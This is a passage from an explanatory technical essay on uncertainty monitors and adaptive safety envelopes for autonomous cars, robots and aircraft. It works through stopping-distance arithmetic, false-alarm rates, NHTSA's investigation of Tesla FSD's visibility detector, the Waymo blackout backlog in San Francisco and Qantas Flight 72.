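EASA therefore treats monitoring largely as a supplement to evidence about the network, while ASTM also offers runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional design assurance. A manufacturer that follows only F3269 may lack the evidence about training and data that EASA expects.

EASA's guidance also covers monitoring of the operational design domain (ODD). The system should check whether its inputs stay within the ranges and distributions for which the applicant has demonstrated its performance, and tell the user when they don't. This check provides a kind of uncertainty signal, but a warning light would satisfy the guidance, and the aircraft's limits would not have to change.

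In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and took comments until February 2026. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, is meant to describe how to develop and certify machine-learning products. It was still a draft in 2025, and its first version focuses on networks that finish training before they enter service.

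The FAA's 2024 roadmap similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed during operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. An envelope that applies a fixed formula to a changing signal fits more easily into the learned category. A filter that recalibrates itself in flight, as adaptive conformal inference does, or retrains its model of the aircraft would be harder to classify, because its later behaviour would depend on data that was unavailable when the regulator approved it.

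## When the signal misses the danger

Even a regulator-approved formula sets the wrong limit if its input is wrong. In the earlier example of a missed danger, the car estimates its detection range at 80 metres when fog has cut it to 40. With braking of 4 m/s² and a delay of half a second, it therefore drives at 23.4 m/s (84 km/h).

It then detects a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. During the delay it covers 23.4 × 0.5 = 11.7 metres, which leaves 28.3 metres for braking. Braking over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 2as, so the car hits the obstacle at

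√(23.4² − 2 × 4 × 28.3) = √(547.6 − 226.4) = 17.9 m/s

This is 64 km/h, and the car still has 59 per cent of its original kinetic energy.

There is a shorter way to get the same result. Let D be the estimated range and d the true one. The car chose its speed so that it could stop in exactly D, which means that v² = 2a(D − vτ). Substituting this into the calculation above gives

impact speed = √(2a(D − d))

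The impact speed therefore depends on the size of the overestimate and the strength of the brakes, but not on the range itself. (If d is shorter than the distance covered during the delay, the car hits the obstacle at full speed.)

| Overestimate of the range | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
| 10 m | 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) |
| 20 m | 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 40 m | 17.9 m/s (64 km/h) |

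Impact speed is proportional to the square root of the error, so an eighth of the error still produces more than a third of the impact speed.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detector

US regulators are investigating whether missed warnings of this kind contributed to Tesla crashes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises it. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view has deteriorated.

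The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 in October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four cars with FSD engaged had crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and was looking into six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also narrows the suspected problem from a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, as the agency described it in 2024, to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

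In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the detector failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only just before the crash. In its answers, Tesla disclosed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. It would presumably not have changed the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

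Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, so the true number may be higher than nine. Even a complete count of crashes would not give the detector's miss rate, which also depends on how often the cameras' view deteriorated and the detector warned the driver in time.

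#### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA requested figures of this kind in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 questions. One question asks for four time intervals:

- from the moment something obscures the view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert
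- from the alert until the system disengages

The agency also asked how far away the system can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. That distance is roughly d in the stopping formula. For each crash, the agency requested the time between the last alert and the impact, and the speed at impact.

The intervals matter because the driver also needs time to respond. Suppose a driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the brake, then slows the car at 6 m/s². At 23.4 m/s, the car covers 58.5 metres before braking and 45.6 metres while braking, so the alert has to come at least 104 metres, or 4.4 seconds, before the obstacle. If the cameras can detect the obstacle only at 40 metres, an alert triggered by the obstacle comes too late, so the detector has to recognise the fog itself.

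An alert can also come in time but go unnoticed. NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening.

#### Tesla's answers and the state of the case

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash. The deadline for the questions about time intervals and detection distances stayed in August. As of early December 2026, the investigation still appears to be open, with no public answer from Tesla to these questions.

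The answers may never become public. Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of its first reply secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them and others might smear its brand with them (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). A later reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

Tesla announced in April 2025 that "direct photon counting" eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes, as NHTSA recorded when it closed the preliminary evaluation. Tesla presented the technique to the agency that July but requested confidentiality for the details (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). Early users began to receive version 15 of FSD in November 2026. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, reports that Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical driver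 interventions but gives no baseline. Even with a baseline, an overall figure like this would not show how well the detector works in fog or glare.

An open investigation does not mean the agency has found a defect in the cars. The agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, then either closes the case or pushes for a recall, according to *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek.

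The case also differs from the adaptive envelopes described so far because the fallback is a person. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it continuously. NHTSA has asked whether the car also slows down by itself when it detects poor visibility, but the agency's main concern is the warning. The crashes therefore provide evidence about uncertainty signals, but little about speed limits that adjust to them.

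A human fallback can also fail, because people may pay less attention to a system that usually works. In 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla about a function that recommended FSD to drivers who might be drowsy. Topka was concerned that the function would encourage overreliance and promote FSD to people unable to supervise it.

### When the monitor fails together with the network

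NHTSA has not published a technical explanation for the missed warnings. One possibility in any system that relies on a single type of sensor is a common-cause failure, in which the same problem disables both the learned component and the monitor that should detect its errors.

Suppose a network overlooks one obstacle in every 1,000, and the monitor misses one in every 100 of those failures. If the two fail independently, both will fail for one obstacle in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the network's failures come from glare that also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses

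0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9 per cent

of the network's failures, and both fail for about one obstacle in 9,200. Improving the monitor hardly helps. If it caught every failure except those from glare, both would still fail for one obstacle in 10,000.

A monitor that shares a camera with the network does not always fail when the network does. Glare that turns half the picture white is easy to recognise from the picture, and in severe fog the image-property monitor for runway landings caught nearly all the network's errors. Thin dust is harder to recognise because it can hide a grey lorry and leave a picture that looks like an empty road.

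Shared training data can have the same effect. NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust it had used to train and test two versions of its "Vision Failsafe", so this detector is apparently a learned component too. If such images were rare in the training data for both the detector and the driving network, both could fail in the same dust cloud. It is not known whether this happened.

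#### Adding an independent sensor

The usual countermeasure is to add a second sensor that works differently. Radar sends out its own radio waves, so sunlight does not dazzle it and fog affects it much less than it affects a camera. If the car slows down whenever either sensor indicates danger, it misses only the dangers that both sensors miss. If each sensor misses 5 per cent of dangers and their misses are independent, both miss the same danger only 0.25 per cent of the time. But the car also slows down for false alarms from either sensor, so two false-alarm rates of 2 per cent combine to almost 4 per cent.

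Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar makes a car less safe. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, although high-resolution radar would be an improvement. The argument has some force if the car merges the radar data into its main picture of the road, because a bad radar reading can corrupt a good camera reading. It is weaker if the radar can only lower the car's speed limit. A noisy radar would then cause unnecessary slowing but could not make the car drive faster than the cameras alone would allow.

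The article's title refers to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA already has the document and has now asked for the data and communications behind it. Electrek has not seen the document and is guessing from its name when it says the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss.

Engineers also have to test whether two sensors fail independently. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of a network's failures, they would need 299 independent failures, and the monitor would have to catch every one. The failures would also have to come from the conditions in which the car will drive, because a monitor that catches failures on sunny days may still miss them in dust.

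### When the signal comes too late

A correct signal may still come too late. Suppose the car is travelling at 23.4 m/s with a true range of 80 metres when it enters a dust cloud that cuts the range to 40 metres. A stationary obstacle is just over 80 metres ahead, so the car has not detected it yet. If the signal drops immediately and the car brakes as hard as it can, it stops just in time.

If the signal lags by a time L, the car travels an extra distance vL at full speed. It then hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2avL), which is the earlier formula with vL as the overestimate. A lag of half a second gives an impact speed of 9.7 m/s (35 km/h), and one second gives 13.7 m/s (49 km/h). After 1.7 seconds, the car is within 40 metres of the obstacle and detects it directly, so the signal no longer helps.

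Designers often accept some lag, for example by combining scores from several camera frames so that one odd image does not raise an alarm. Adaptive conformal inference reacts only after misses, which can cluster just as the car enters the fog.

The Tesla crashes illustrate when residual checks can shorten the lag. If a car has been tracking a lorry 50 metres ahead and the lorry disappears from the network's output, the residual is large in the next frame. A real lorry cannot vanish between frames, so the system can keep it in its plan, assume that it may brake, and slow down. But if the network never detected the lorry, the system has no prediction to compare with the next image, and the residual is zero.

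Keeping vanished objects in the plan can make the car brake for an empty lane, for example if the lorry took an exit while dust hid it. Designers therefore have to limit how long the system keeps a hidden object in the plan, and the system will again miss a lorry that stays hidden for longer than this limit.

### When all the outputs agree

Ensemble disagreement can stay low when all the networks make the same mistake, as in the slippery-road experiment. In the dust cloud, five networks could all classify the road as empty with high confidence. Small, deliberate changes to an input can also distort a network's confidence, so an attacker may be able to keep an error from showing up in the signal.

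A residual check against new sensor readings can reveal a shared error once its effects are visible, as it did on the slippery road. With a hidden lorry, the check may not reveal the error until the lorry comes into view at 40 metres.

A better approach here is to require evidence that the road is empty. Most detectors look for obstacles and treat a stretch of road as free if they find none. The system could instead count a stretch as free only if it recognises the road surface or the lane markings there. If dust hides the markings beyond 40 metres, d is at most 40 metres, even if all five networks output full confidence that they would have detected a lorry. This approach fails when markings are worn or covered in snow, because the car would slow down even on a clear day. It also misses obstacles that leave the markings visible, such as low debris in the middle of the lane.

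### When engineers tune the threshold for fewer alarms

Some misses result from the choice of threshold. Suppose a visibility detector gives each scene a score, and the scores average 0 in clear conditions and 2 in poor ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. With a threshold of 1, the detector raises a false alarm in 16 per cent of clear scenes and misses 16 per cent of poor ones. Drivers would soon complain about so many alarms. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms to 2 per cent of clear scenes, but the detector then misses half of the poor ones.

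NHTSA has asked Tesla for details of every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking related to poor visibility, including any change in the number of real dangers missed. The request is not evidence that Tesla accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Engineers can counter this by improving the signal, for instance with more training images of dust, so that the scores for clear and poor conditions overlap less. If the average score in poor conditions rose from 2 to 4, a threshold of 2 would give a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of only 2 per cent each. But engineers can collect images only of the kinds of poor visibility they think of, and the detector may give low scores to other kinds.

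### A margin that confidence cannot remove

None of these countermeasures catches every miss, so a designer can also limit how far the envelope may widen. The system then keeps a minimum margin even when the uncertainty signal indicates that the learned component is completely reliable.

For the car, this could mean capping the range in the stopping formula at 60 metres. The highest permitted speed is then −2 + √(4 + 480) = 20 m/s (72 km/h). If the signal indicates 80 metres and the true range is 40, the cap reduces the overestimate from 40 metres to 20, and the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s instead of 17.9, with half the kinetic energy. The cap also slows the car on a clear day, when ten kilometres take 8.3 minutes instead of 7.1.

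The same idea works for the robot that drives towards a wall. Its speed limit is γh − βσ, where h is its distance from the wall and σ is the estimated uncertainty. Let γ = 1 per second and β = 2. If σ wrongly falls to 0.05 m/s while a sloping floor pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.4 m/s, the margin βσ is only 0.1 m/s, and a robot that starts 2 metres away and always drives at its speed limit hits the wall after about two seconds. If the designer sets a minimum margin of 0.4 m/s, the robot slows down as it approaches and does not reach the wall.

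A minimum margin works regardless of why the signal failed, so it also protects against shared faults and errors nobody has thought of. But it covers only errors no larger than the margin itself. To rule out the crash in the example, the designer would have to cap the range at 40 metres and the speed at 16 m/s, which is the fixed envelope that the adaptive one was supposed to replace.

One compromise is to require two sources for the wider envelope. The car could assume a range of 40 metres by default and a longer one only when the cameras and the radar both support it, taking the smaller of their two estimates. A single wrong signal could then no longer cause the crash at 64 km/h, though a common cause that made both signals wrong still could. The car would also slow to 16 m/s whenever either sensor underestimated the range, even on an empty road in clear weather.

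## When the signal raises a false alarm or the fallback does harm

A car that slows to 16 m/s on an empty road arrives a few minutes late. If a false alarm instead makes it stop in a motorway lane, a lorry may hit it from behind. Every fallback carries some risk, and a tighter envelope triggers it more often. When many vehicles run the same software, a single event can trigger the fallback in all of them at once.

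### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose a monitor checks a car once a minute. It detects 99 per cent of dangers (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe minutes. Danger is present in one minute out of 10,000, or about once in 167 hours of driving. A million minutes then look like this:

| | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Danger present | 100 | 99 |
| No danger | 999,900 | 9,999 |

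Only 99 of 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1 per cent. In general, with sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and a share p of dangerous minutes, the share of correct alarms is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent would add only one correct alarm. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01 per cent.

The alarm is still informative because it raises the probability of danger from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. There are 101 false alarms for every real one, so responding reduces total harm only if it prevents more than 101 times as much harm in the real case as it causes in a false one. Slowing down a little on a quiet road probably meets that condition, but stopping abruptly in a fast lane may not.

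In a fleet of 800 cars, the same monitor would raise eight false alarms a minute. If a person has to check each one, the fallback depends on how many people are available.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding.

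Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars on the road, and the requests had worked in smaller outages.

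The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of them, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the figure does not show how many requests were unnecessary. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

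The authority's summary of a city hearing also lists harm to people who had nothing to do with the taxis. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Each car had waited to avoid a small risk at its own intersection. A safety envelope that covers only the car's surroundings doesn't account for the delays a stopped car can cause to emergency vehicles farther away.

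#### How a backlog grows

A moderate rise in requests for remote help can immobilise a large part of a fleet. Suppose 800 cars each request help once an hour, or about 13 requests a minute in total, and the remote staff can answer 25 a minute. The staff then have plenty of spare capacity.

In a blackout, each car might need help once every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet of 800 then makes 40 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 25, so a queue grows until 300 cars are standing still. The queue then stops growing because the 500 cars still driving make only 25 requests a minute. Each stopped car waits 12 minutes for its turn. Stopped cars also slow the traffic around them, which may lead to more requests.

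Waymo's real figures are not public. At the hearing, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

#### Criticism and the fix

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that several experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later blamed the backlog. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said the outage was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher, saw no software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure", according to Fortune (2025).

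The backlog seems to be part of the cause, but the design of the cars contributed too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that simply pausing in an active lane would not qualify. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Software that treats each car as independent may be unable to work out which one has to move first.

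Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The company says it wants the cars to cross such intersections "more decisively".

Whether a human check is worth the wait depends on how common dark traffic lights are. Suppose that on an ordinary day one light in 10,000 is dark, and the car's network recognises every dark light but also classifies one lit light in 10,000 as dark. About half the lights it classifies as dark are then lit. If the car treats those as four-way stops, it could run a red light, so the check is worth the wait. If nine lights in ten are dark, only about one "dark" classification in 90,000 is wrong, and a human check would catch almost no errors.

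The mark showing a power outage on the map has to be correct. If it stays after the power returns, half of the lights marked as dark are working again, and the cars no longer check as often.

The fix also covers only dark traffic lights. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

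Making cars hesitate less has its own risks. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways that same month, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, gives no sign that the blackout update played a part. Still, entering a closed road is the opposite error to waiting at an open one, so a company that tunes its cars to reduce one error has to watch for the other.

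### Qantas Flight 72

Unlike the passive fallback in San Francisco, the envelope protection on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, moved the aircraft itself. The flight had no learned component, and the software followed its specification, but the case is relevant because the envelope protection acted on bad data.

The A330's flight computers protect it from stalling. If the angle of attack gets too high, they push the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains in *In-flight upset* (2011) how they obtained that angle from three measuring units:

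1. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three, they kept the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a unit stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with the third.

This method handled nearly every fault. In 2006, the same unit produced false readings for half an hour without affecting the flight path. In 2008, unit 1 again sent many brief spikes, and the computers filtered out almost all of them. But one spike started the 1.2-second hold and ended within a second, and another was present just as the hold ran out.

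The second spike put the angle at 50.6 degrees, while unit 2 correctly measured 2.3. The average was about 26 degrees, far above the stall limit. Two protections responded together, one with up to 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other with up to 6, for a combined command of 10 degrees. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

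A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers would have treated a value above 30 degrees as implausible and switched off the stronger combination, leaving only the 6-degree protection. The spike would have had to exceed 57.7 degrees for this to happen. A range check that catches absurd values therefore still lets through wrong values that are plausible.

The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and judged the fault very unlikely to cause the loss of an aircraft. The case is therefore little evidence of how often envelope protection does harm, but it shows that three sensors and a consistency check are not enough if the logic has a gap between two modes of operation. The ATSB advises manufacturers to examine how different input values affect a system in each mode, and particularly during transitions, of which an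 envelope that keeps changing has many more.

Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings keep jumping.

### Teslas that stopped in live lanes

Two fatal crashes in the United States show the danger of stopping on a fast road, but not why the cars stopped. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a lorry clipped a stationary Tesla Model 3 from behind in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into a second lorry. Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup truck hit another stationary Model 3 on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

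Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with the US regulator. Both reports give the car's speed as 0 mph and the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area.

Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* names phantom braking (braking for an obstacle that does not exist) as the obvious suspect in the Florida crash. It also acknowledges that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system kept the car stopped. The public record fits both explanations, so these crashes are not evidence of a false alarm.

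Traffic in that Florida lane moves at 65 mph, or 29 m/s. A lorry driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels 44 metres before braking and another 106 metres while braking. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver therefore has to recognise it from about 150 metres away, at night, on a road where drivers don't expect one.

### The freezing robot

A robot can also stop without any alarm, because it predicts that every available path is unsafe. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

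Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide meets a pedestrian in the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. The pedestrian takes up 0.3 metres on each side of the centre line, and the forecast adds another 0.4 metres on each side for every second ahead. After t seconds, the free space on either side is

2 − 0.3 − 0.4t

This becomes narrower than the robot after 2.75 seconds. If the two are 6 metres apart and each moves at 1 m/s, they will meet after 3 seconds, so the planner finds no way past and the robot stops.

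The stop is short with one pedestrian because the forecast covers less time as the person comes closer. In a crowd, someone further away always seems to block the route. A single person's region fills the whole corridor after 4.25 seconds.

A false alarm makes this worse. If the uncertainty signal doubles the forecast's growth rate to 0.8 metres per second, the gap closes after 1.4 seconds instead of 2.75. Standing still is not always safe either. In the campus test by Lekeufack and colleagues, recorded pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. UNISafe can also leave a robot stuck, though the cause there is unfamiliar states.

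The forecast in this example does not account for people usually stepping aside for each other. A planner that assumes they will make room will find a path, but the robot may then drive into someone who is looking at a phone. The robot could first move slowly to one side and continue only if the person responds. This may work well on a pavement, but there is hardly time for it at motorway speeds.

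### Reducing the harm

The easiest improvement is often a milder first response. If the car on the Florida freeway had slowed to 40 mph instead of stopping, the lorry behind it would have needed to slow by only 11 m/s, and a gap of 32 metres would have been enough instead of 150. A graded response also suits an alarm that is correct 1 per cent of the time, because the car slows a little at first and brakes harder only if further evidence makes danger more likely.

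However, a mild response does less when the danger is real. The A330's protections responded at almost full strength to data from one faulty unit. A gentler command would have injured fewer people, but it might have come too late in a real stall.

Checking again a moment after an alarm provides some of that further evidence. Suppose the monitor described above responds only if the second check agrees with the first. If the errors of the two checks are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1 to 0.01 per cent, sensitivity falls only from 99 to 98 per cent, and about half of the confirmed alarms are correct. But the cause of a false alarm, such as a shadow on the road, often lasts longer than a moment. If one false alarm in ten repeats at the second check, only 9 per cent of the confirmed alarms are correct.

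Confirmation also costs time, and half a second of lag was enough for a 35 km/h impact in the dust-cloud example. How long to wait should therefore depend on which error is worse at that moment. The A330 already worked this way near the ground, where a needless dive is most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the angle stayed too high for two seconds. The computers rejected a faulty unit after one second, so spikes from a single unit could not trigger it there. (Hysteresis prevents rapid switching but does not make the first alarm any more reliable.)

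The choice of fallback can also depend on the situation. A car could pull over if the alarm comes before it enters a dark intersection, but it should usually keep going if it is already halfway across. On a motorway, reaching the shoulder is normally better than stopping in the lane. Matching the fallback to the situation is probably the most valuable remedy, because it reduces the harm of every false alarm without slowing the car's response to a real one. But the car needs perception to find the shoulder, and perception may be what has failed. Planning and checking a route to the shoulder before the alarm avoids some of this problem, as with the stored fallback plans described earlier.

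None of these changes prevents a thousand cars from reacting to the same event, so somebody has to manage the fleet as a whole. In the backlog example, the remote staff could support 500 moving cars. If the control centre had parked slightly more than 300 of the 800 cars as soon as requests surged, the rest could have kept driving with short waits. About as many cars would have been out of service as without a limit, but they would have been at the kerb instead of in the intersections.

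A limit on simultaneous requests needs a safe default for the cars it turns away, because otherwise they are still waiting for help but are no longer counted in the queue. The control centre also has to act early, since cars cannot reach a parking space through streets that are already jammed. In December 2025, Waymo took almost an hour after the surge began to suspend its service, and its new alert should help it act sooner.

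In November 2026, Waymo paused its entire San Francisco service before a series of storms arrived, without waiting for the requests, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. That precaution is sensible while residents have other ways to travel, but it would be a much worse fallback in a city that relied on robotaxis for an evacuation. Smith wants emergency plans to cover that kind of mass dependence too.
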